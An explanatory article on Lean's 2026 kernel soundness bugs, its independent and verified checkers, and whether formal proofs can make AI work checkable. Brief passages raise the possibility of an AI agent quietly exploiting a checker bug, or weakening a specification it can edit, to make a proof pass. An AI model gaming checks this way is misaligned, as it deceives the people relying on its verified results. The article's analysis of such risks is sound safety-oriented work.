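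Three days later Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians have failed to settle it for nearly a century. Kumar produced his proof with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it.

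On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan cut the proof down to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof in Lean. Any statement follows from `False`, so the same method could have proved both the Collatz conjecture and its negation. Gopinathan reported the fault, and the developers had a fix ready within an hour and released the corrected version the same day.

The fault lay in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. An inductive type is one that a user defines from constructors, as with zero and successor for the natural numbers. It is nested if the new type appears inside another one, as in this definition of a tree:

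```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

In Lean, a user can define a tree type in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To work out how induction should operate on these trees, the kernel generates an auxiliary type that stands in for "list of trees". The outer type, here `List`, takes the type of its elements as a parameter. If an outer type had a parameter that its constructors never used, the kernel dropped that parameter when it built the auxiliary type, and did not type-check the expression the user had supplied for it. A badly typed expression in that position could lead to a proof of `False`.

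An ordinary user could not have triggered this fault by accident, because Lean's elaborator, which handles definitions before they reach the kernel, checks these parameters and rejects bad ones. Exploiting the fault required a metaprogram that sent the definition straight to the kernel. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) calls the fault a programming mistake in the kernel rather than a flaw in Lean's logic.

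Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, the main external checker, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. nanoda checked the parameters that the official kernel missed, but it had an unrelated fault in how it handled projections, which are expressions that extract one part of a structure, such as the first half of a pair. It did not verify the name given for the structure's type. The false proof passed both checkers because it put an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted in the place that the official kernel did not check.

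Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's fault, and Bailey had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. The false proof passed only because the copy of nanoda was a week old. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such faults had just become available.

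### The bug hunt

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the developers search for more faults with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The system found further programming mistakes in the official kernel, and the developers fixed them all. De Moura reports that exploiting these mistakes also required metaprogramming, and that nanoda caught every one.

Other checkers and proof assistants also had faults that summer, according to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026). He describes two worries about stronger models. They had become very good at finding faults, and some people wondered whether an agent asked for a difficult proof might quietly exploit one instead of finding a valid proof. Breitner called the second worry theoretical. As of December, he had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts that made an agent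 look sneaky.

That is one expert's experience, and a successful exploit in a very long proof might go unnoticed. The stricter tests that the Lean Language Reference recommends for unreviewed AI proofs therefore still make sense.

### Does the kernel do too much?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's design makes such faults more likely. He argues that in set theory or simple type theory, a kernel needs only a few basic principles, from which users can construct inductive types and recursive functions. A mistake in the construction cannot produce a contradiction because the kernel still checks every step. Lean instead builds inductive types into the kernel. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) cites Bertrand Russell's comparison between theft and postulating what one wants, rather than doing the "honest toil" of constructing it, though he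 acknowledges that the toil is laborious. He points out that Rocq, another proof assistant based on dependent type theory, has also had soundness bugs from features in its kernel.

Paulson also objects to storing proof terms. In the 1970s Robin Milner designed a programming language in which only the rules of inference can create an object of type "theorem". A program that holds such an object must have followed the rules, so it doesn't need to keep the proof. Lean's supporters say that stored proofs are useful because a second checker can examine them. Paulson replied that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the first had missed, and nanoda had just failed to catch this one. He compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere and finding that it doesn't work either when the first car breaks down.

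He acknowledges that his own system, Isabelle, has had soundness bugs. For anyone who cares most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a version of HOL Light with a proof of its correctness.

The developers defend independent checking on the grounds that the false proof needed two different faults in two programs, and that a fix already existed for one of them. The bug hunt gave them better evidence. De Moura reported its results two days after Paulson's post, including several soundness errors in the official kernel that nanoda did catch. The errors came from a deliberate search rather than from proofs that anyone had relied on, but they show that an independent checker can work as a backup.

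De Moura defends proof terms in response to a separate proposal to restrict metaprogramming so that nobody could express such an attack. He calls the proposal misguided because an attacker can bypass the elaborator by writing Lean's compiled files directly or by altering memory. The kernel has to reject bad terms by itself, in its own process, and proof terms make this separation possible. The same reasoning applies to Milner's design, which relies on the programming language to protect theorems inside a running program, where code that can overwrite memory could forge a theorem.

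The developers have moved some way towards Paulson's position on the size of the kernel. Breitner thinks the concerns about the theory of nested types were overblown, though he concedes that the code involves "hairy bookkeeping". In August he released a tool that constructs any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and proves that the result obeys the expected rules. This is the laborious work Paulson had in mind, but the tool does it outside the official kernel, which still handles inductive types itself. A separate project is simplifying the kernel's logic so that checkers are easier to write.

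### Axiom lists and Comparator

The quickest safeguard is to check the list of axioms that a theorem depends on. In September the security company Trail of Bits published a short joke "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor showed the usual signs of success. The proof made Lean run compiled code and accept the result as an axiom. For extreme inputs, the compiled version of one text-handling function gave a result that contradicted the function's logical definition. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) notes that the axiom list revealed the trick, because it contained a fourth axiom in addition to the three standard ones.

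The list of axioms doesn't help when the fault is in the kernel. A proof like Kumar's needs no suspicious axiom, because the kernel accepts its invalid step.

A program called Comparator provides stronger protection. Someone who trusts neither the proof nor its author first writes the theorem's statement in a separate file, the "challenge". Comparator then does the following:

1. It builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code can do little damage.
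2. It exports the proof term to a file.
3. Outside the sandbox, it validates the file and runs the proof through the kernel again.
4. It checks that the theorem matches the one in the challenge.

This defeats metaprograms that tamper with Lean while it runs, including any that exploited the fault of 22 July. It did not stop the Collatz exploit, because the export preserved the bad definition and the official kernel accepted it again. The developers' public Comparator site now also runs nanoda by default, and they update nanoda daily. Users still have to trust the sandbox, Comparator's own code and whoever wrote the challenge.

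The challenge for Fermat's Last Theorem was easy to write because Mathlib already contained a statement of the theorem. Anthropic used a comparator to confirm that its theorem matched that statement, and Buzzard ran Comparator himself and got the same result.

### Independent checkers and "lake check"

Testing is a weak way to find soundness bugs because, as *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains, they usually involve errors the developer never thought of and so never wrote a test for. The paper proposes a second implementation of the checker, lean4lean, which Mathlib co-founder Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean. If the two checkers disagree about a proof, at least one has a fault.

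Checking a proof with several checkers works best if they don't share code or design. The checker lean4lean shared the official kernel's Collatz fault because it copied the kernel's treatment of inductive types, but nanoda, which has a separate design, did not have the fault. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of checkers, now has 36.

Until October, using several proof checkers took some effort. Lean 4.35 introduced the command `lake check`, which exports a whole project and rechecks it in a sandbox with a stripped-down version of the official kernel. The `--paranoid` option also runs four other checkers (nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron) and a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory, where the ordinary kernel might silently give a wrong answer.

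### con-leche and con-ron

Two checkers can still have faults that let the same invalid proof pass both, as Kumar's proof showed. A checker that had been proved correct would remove most of that risk. Carneiro had been working for years on a correctness proof for lean4lean, but in July it did not yet cover inductive types. Finishing that part would have exposed the Collatz fault.

Looking for a quicker route, Breitner asked Claude on 30 July to modify nanoda so that it justified each step in set theory. Whenever the checker simplified one expression to another, for example, it would also have to prove that both described the same set. After a few weeks this version could handle a good part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping and repeated type checks needed for the justifications made it too slow, and Breitner abandoned it. The tool for constructing inductive types came out of this attempt.

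con-leche has a single proof about the checker as a whole, so it doesn't have to justify every step as it runs. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem says that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, that collection has a model in set theory. In such a model each type corresponds to a set and each term to a member of its set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it.

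The proof depends on two things outside con-leche, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The first is the consistency of the set theory used for the model. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The second is the official Lean kernel, which checked the proof, so con-leche's guarantee still relies partly on the program it is meant to back up. An error in the proof could have survived only through a fault in that kernel.

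The proof covers the checking algorithm as written in Lean, but not the compiler that turns it into a running program or the runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and handles very large numbers. In April, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reported a memory error in Lean's runtime, found by testing a compression program that had been proved correct in Lean.

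con-ron deals with this gap. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. The two checkers run on different compilers and runtimes, which are unlikely to have the same fault. A false proof that got past both would probably need a separate fault in each.

Although con-leche is verified, it executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. In October, de Moura expected Carneiro to finish verifying lean4lean within months, which would make it the third verified checker supplied with Lean.

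### The problem of size

Buzzard could not at first compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. On that machine, the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, although it has only about five times as many lines. A fast checker such as con-leche doesn't remove the need for this step, because compiling the project produces the proof terms that the checker checks.

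At least one Lean project, on the General Courtade–Kumar theorem, is already larger. These are de Moura's counts from October, with the Liquid Tensor Experiment for comparison:

| Lean project | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| Liquid Tensor Experiment (2022) | 90,967 |
| Mathlib | 2.5 million |
| Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library | over 3 million |
| Anthropic's Fermat proof | over 13 million |
| General Courtade–Kumar theorem | over 50 million |

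Some proposed libraries would exceed a billion lines. De Moura says the current approach to external checking does not scale to libraries of this size. The Lean FRO is working on a binary format for exported proofs and on incremental checking, which would let an external checker skip the parts of a project that have not changed since the last run.

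## Whether Lean can make AI reasoning checkable

Lean has checked every line of Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so mathematicians can accept the proof even though nobody will read all of it. Some researchers want to use the same method well beyond mathematics, to let people rely on the work of AI systems they have no reason to trust.

### The argument and where it came from

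The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems increasingly produce work that is too long or too hard for people to review.
2. People can require an AI system to supply a formal proof that its work is correct.
3. A small checker, written independently of the AI system, can confirm the proof.
4. People can then accept the work without trusting the AI system, as long as they trust the checker and understand the statement it checked.

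Checking a theorem's statement takes less effort than checking its proof because the statement is usually much shorter. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, where checking that the short statement expresses the intended claim is far less work than auditing the proof. He adds that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof at all.

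Christian Szegedy, then at Google, made an early case for checkable AI reasoning in his 2020 paper *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, though he was mainly interested in how machines could learn to reason. He argued that a system that translated mathematical texts into formal language could check its own work and might learn to reason across mathematics and computer science.

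In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro turned the idea into a safety proposal, *Provably Safe Systems*. They wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts at any task, to run only on hardware that runs a program only with proof that the program meets safety requirements. They reasoned that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. In one of their scenarios, terrorists try to use an AGI to design and spread a virus, but the design program, computer chips, DNA synthesis machine and drones will not work without a proof of safety.

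*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues, set out a general form of this programme in 2024, with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, given the world model.

De Moura's February 2026 essay, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, makes the more modest case that AI systems should prove that the software they write is correct. He also wants the checker to come from someone other than the AI's vendor, since a company that supplied both would have a conflict of interest.

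### Does the formal statement say what people think it says?

Faults in the kernel are less of a threat to this argument now that Lean has verified checkers. It is harder to make sure that the formal statement means what people think it means. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of a mismatch "specification risk" and leave the human responsible for it.

In his Xena post, Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

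```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean accepts as well-formed the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The statement is false, though, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake. Mistakes that make a statement weaker than intended are more dangerous, because they make it easier to prove. In the extreme case, a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, and any conclusion then has a valid proof.

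Sometimes the Lean code is about a different theorem from the paper's main one. Buzzard found this in about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem of each result would be wrong about one time in eight.

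Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and a theorem lists them all, including 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. The start-up Axiom has announced a Lean proof of this theorem. The theorem's Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

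That evidence covers only one kind of error in the definitions. If a faulty definition left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it, but the proof would still go through if the error let extra groups onto the list.

People who know the subject can often check a Lean statement without much training in Lean. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) reports that about ten hours of classes prepared him to check that AI models had formalized his research papers correctly. But he already knew what each theorem was supposed to state, because he had written the papers.

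A project at Meta relied mostly on other AI models to make this check. In spring 2026 its researchers announced that they had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes the reactions of Lean users. One examined a book for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Another found that in algebraic geometry the system had proved only what Mathlib already contained.

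### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite. It published a paper in ordinary mathematical language with a Lean formalization. Scientific American reported that the company said Lean had certified the proof. The magazine added that this "all but guarantees its correctness".

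That report conflates the claim that the theorem is true with the claim that the written proof is correct. A Lean check supports only the first, because the proof Lean checked may differ from the one in the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues show how this can happen with an example from school algebra. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model used the correct factorization instead, and the code compiled. A user who checked only that the code compiled might have concluded that the faulty proof was sound.

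They found two mismatches of this kind in the Navier–Stokes work:

- One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves less.
- The paper and the Lean code bound the same pressure term with different formulas, which they reach by different arguments.

These are intermediate steps, and the Lean proof reaches the final theorem by a different route. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is correct and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Their criticism matters most to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper or reuse its lemmas. Anyone who cites the bound with m + 4 derivatives, for example, relies on a result that Lean may never have checked. Bastounis and colleagues therefore recommend the usual peer review for such papers.

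AI models may help find these gaps. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages, it described each mismatch in under four minutes, although confirming the mismatches by hand took much longer.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of autoformalization. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For one of them, p, the textbook's author defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation

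p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The identity is trivial, but it makes sense only if n exists. If the equation has a solution for every natural number, neither n nor r exists, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark. Lean will not report an error, because its function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore compiles, with r equal to 1.

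According to the theorem, when k is at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial on the list whether n exists. This holds even if the algorithm can use an oracle for the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. More elaborate definitions of n make the question harder without limit. The researchers conclude, informally, that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem".

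This conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that the translator always answers, is never wrong, and handles an infinite family of examples built to be undecidable. The theorem does not rule out a translator that sometimes returns "unknown". A careful translator could also write "suppose such an n exists" into the Lean statement, where readers would see it. The theorem gives no estimate of how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong. The errors in Meta's textbooks are better evidence of a practical problem.

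### Software: the zlib proof

For software, the statement that people have to check is a specification. As a shortcut, De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. The AI system then proves that the two always give the same result.

His main example is zlib, a widely used compression library written in C. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude rewrite it in Lean with little human guidance. The new version passed the original library's tests, and Claude then proved theorems about it. The most important one is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it gives back the original data.

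The size limit comes from Claude's use of "fuel", a cap on the number of steps, in constructing the proof. It has nothing to do with compression. De Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed the limit.

The theorem would also hold for a program that merely copied its input, so other theorems and the tests have to show that this one compresses data in the zlib format.

In April 2026 the programmer behind kirancodes.me set a Claude agent to attack the new library. He first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent would not give up on learning that the code had a proof. Over about 19 hours it ran the program on more than 105 million inputs, many of them malformed. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere:

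- **A buffer overflow in Lean's runtime.** A 156-byte ZIP file can claim to contain an enormous amount of data. When the runtime calculated how much memory to reserve, the number grew too large and wrapped round to a tiny one, so the program could write past the end of the space it had reserved. This affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.
- **A crash in the archive reader.** This part of the program believed the size stated in a ZIP file and asked for more memory than the computer had. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first. Claude had proved nothing about the archive reader.

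The proof held up for the code it covered, and the tester called that the remarkable result. But users run the whole program, including the runtime and the archive reader, and an attacker can target its weakest part.

Proofs about ordinary code are also still harder for AI systems than competition mathematics. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that solved 669 of the 672 competition problems in PutnamBench. They then had AI models solve programming puzzles in Rust, and translated the solutions into Lean with an existing tool. Given 30 minutes for each statement, the system proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements about these programs. The code proofs are harder partly because computers store whole numbers in a fixed amount of space, so a proof has to show that no calculation overflows.

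The researchers had one agent write each statement of a specification and a different agent prove or disprove it without changing a word, because an agent that can edit a statement may weaken it until it is easy to prove. When the second agent disproved a statement that was supposed to be true, the researchers knew that either the program or the specification was wrong.

A Lean proof doesn't settle what a program ought to do. De Moura acknowledges that a specification for a voting system or a medical device expresses values as well as logic. Making the specification formal and public lets people see and debate those values.

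### AI safety

A proof certifies one output of an AI system. It does not show why the model produced that output, what reasoning it left out, or what it will do next. This hardly matters for a theorem, since a valid proof from an untrustworthy source is still valid. It matters more when the model also decides what to build or acts on its own. A file that contains a valid proof can also do harm. Buzzard put Anthropic's Fermat proof in a sandbox before trying to compile it, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

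In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described one way to deal with a model's hidden workings. Researchers applied an automated method to a neural network that had learned to add numbers, and it produced a Python program that did the same thing. They then proved in Dafny, a verification language, that the program adds all numbers correctly. Tegmark called this a toy example. The proof covers only the extracted program, so people would have to use that program in place of the network.

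Claims about the physical world raise a further difficulty, because a proof about the world is a proof about a model of it. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to look for design errors in its landing software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software and programming failures make up about 20% of the risk to a Mars mission, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

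Dickson then considers a proof that a DNA synthesis machine can never make anything dangerous. Such a proof would need a model of what any DNA sequence does in a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also have to start from detailed measurements of the body. A buyer would still have to confirm that the machine in the laboratory matched the one in the proof. Users of an online chatbot have no way to make a similar check.

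Dalrymple and colleagues ask for something weaker, a proof that the risk stays below a cautious limit. But the limit is only as reliable as the model it is based on. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says proposals of this kind ask for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

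Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers do not have to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday phenomena, and that engineers have formal models based on it. Other readers disagreed about how much this helps. One doubted that anyone could use the fundamental theory to predict in detail how water freezes without having seen the experiments.

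Another reader objected that although programmers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, they cannot prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To do that, they would first have to describe every system the program might affect and every way it might go wrong.

A reader asked Omohundro whether he really hoped to prove that an AGI would behave safely. Omohundro said his focus was on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, through software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack, and hardware that does not leak secrets. This goal is close to de Moura's programme and much more realistic than proving that a machine can never harm anyone. The reader answered that it could only be a partial solution, since a hostile AI system could build its own infrastructure elsewhere.

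Omohundro also passed on a forecast that AI systems would prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. The forecast came true, but this does little to answer Dickson, who had already accepted that AI would probably help with proofs. He thought the main difficulties were modelling the world and specifying what counts as harm, and better theorem provers do not remove those difficulties.

### Does a proof that nobody understands count as knowledge?

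Even in pure mathematics, people disagree about what they gain from a checked proof that nobody understands. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes theorems that Lean has checked but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he writes that he does not know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

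Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. Lean can fill the sceptic's role, but mathematicians learn by filling it themselves. For example, anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees why it can't cross at more than two. A certificate of the same fact would not show them why.

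By Friedman's standard, few mathematicians know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, since most have never worked through the proof and rely on experts. Lean is probably better than those experts at checking whether every step is valid. But the experts can also explain the proof, while nobody can explain a proof that only machines have read.

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) compares such proofs to software. People use neural networks that play chess or recognise cats although nobody can explain how they do it, and a program counts as a program as long as it runs. Mathematicians have a similarly formal definition of proof, due to David Hilbert, in which every statement is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. Nesterov writes that they have long boasted of its objectivity while almost never writing proofs that way. Now that AI systems do, mathematicians have to say what else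 they want from a proof.

Many mathematicians answer that they want understanding. A September 2026 declaration begun by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, called problem-solving only a tool and proxy for conceptual understanding. Bastounis and colleagues make the same point about the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians want to know whether it is true, but they also hope that the ideas in a proof will help with other problems, and they are unlikely to extract those ideas from millions of lines of Lean.

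Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, cares most about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability "in support of science and civilization". A checked proof is enough for that purpose, because an engineer who relies on a theorem seldom needs to know why it is true.

Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Mathlib, finds the appeal to understanding too vague. In *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he proposes formalization by hand as one way to make understanding concrete. Published definitions and proofs seldom suit Lean as they stand, so a person has to rethink them first. The finished code is then evidence that somebody understood the argument, unless an AI system wrote it.

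Taylor uses Lean both to check theorems and to understand them. When he wants to know quickly whether a theorem is correct, he has AI models formalize it, but he thinks formalizing a theorem to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it.
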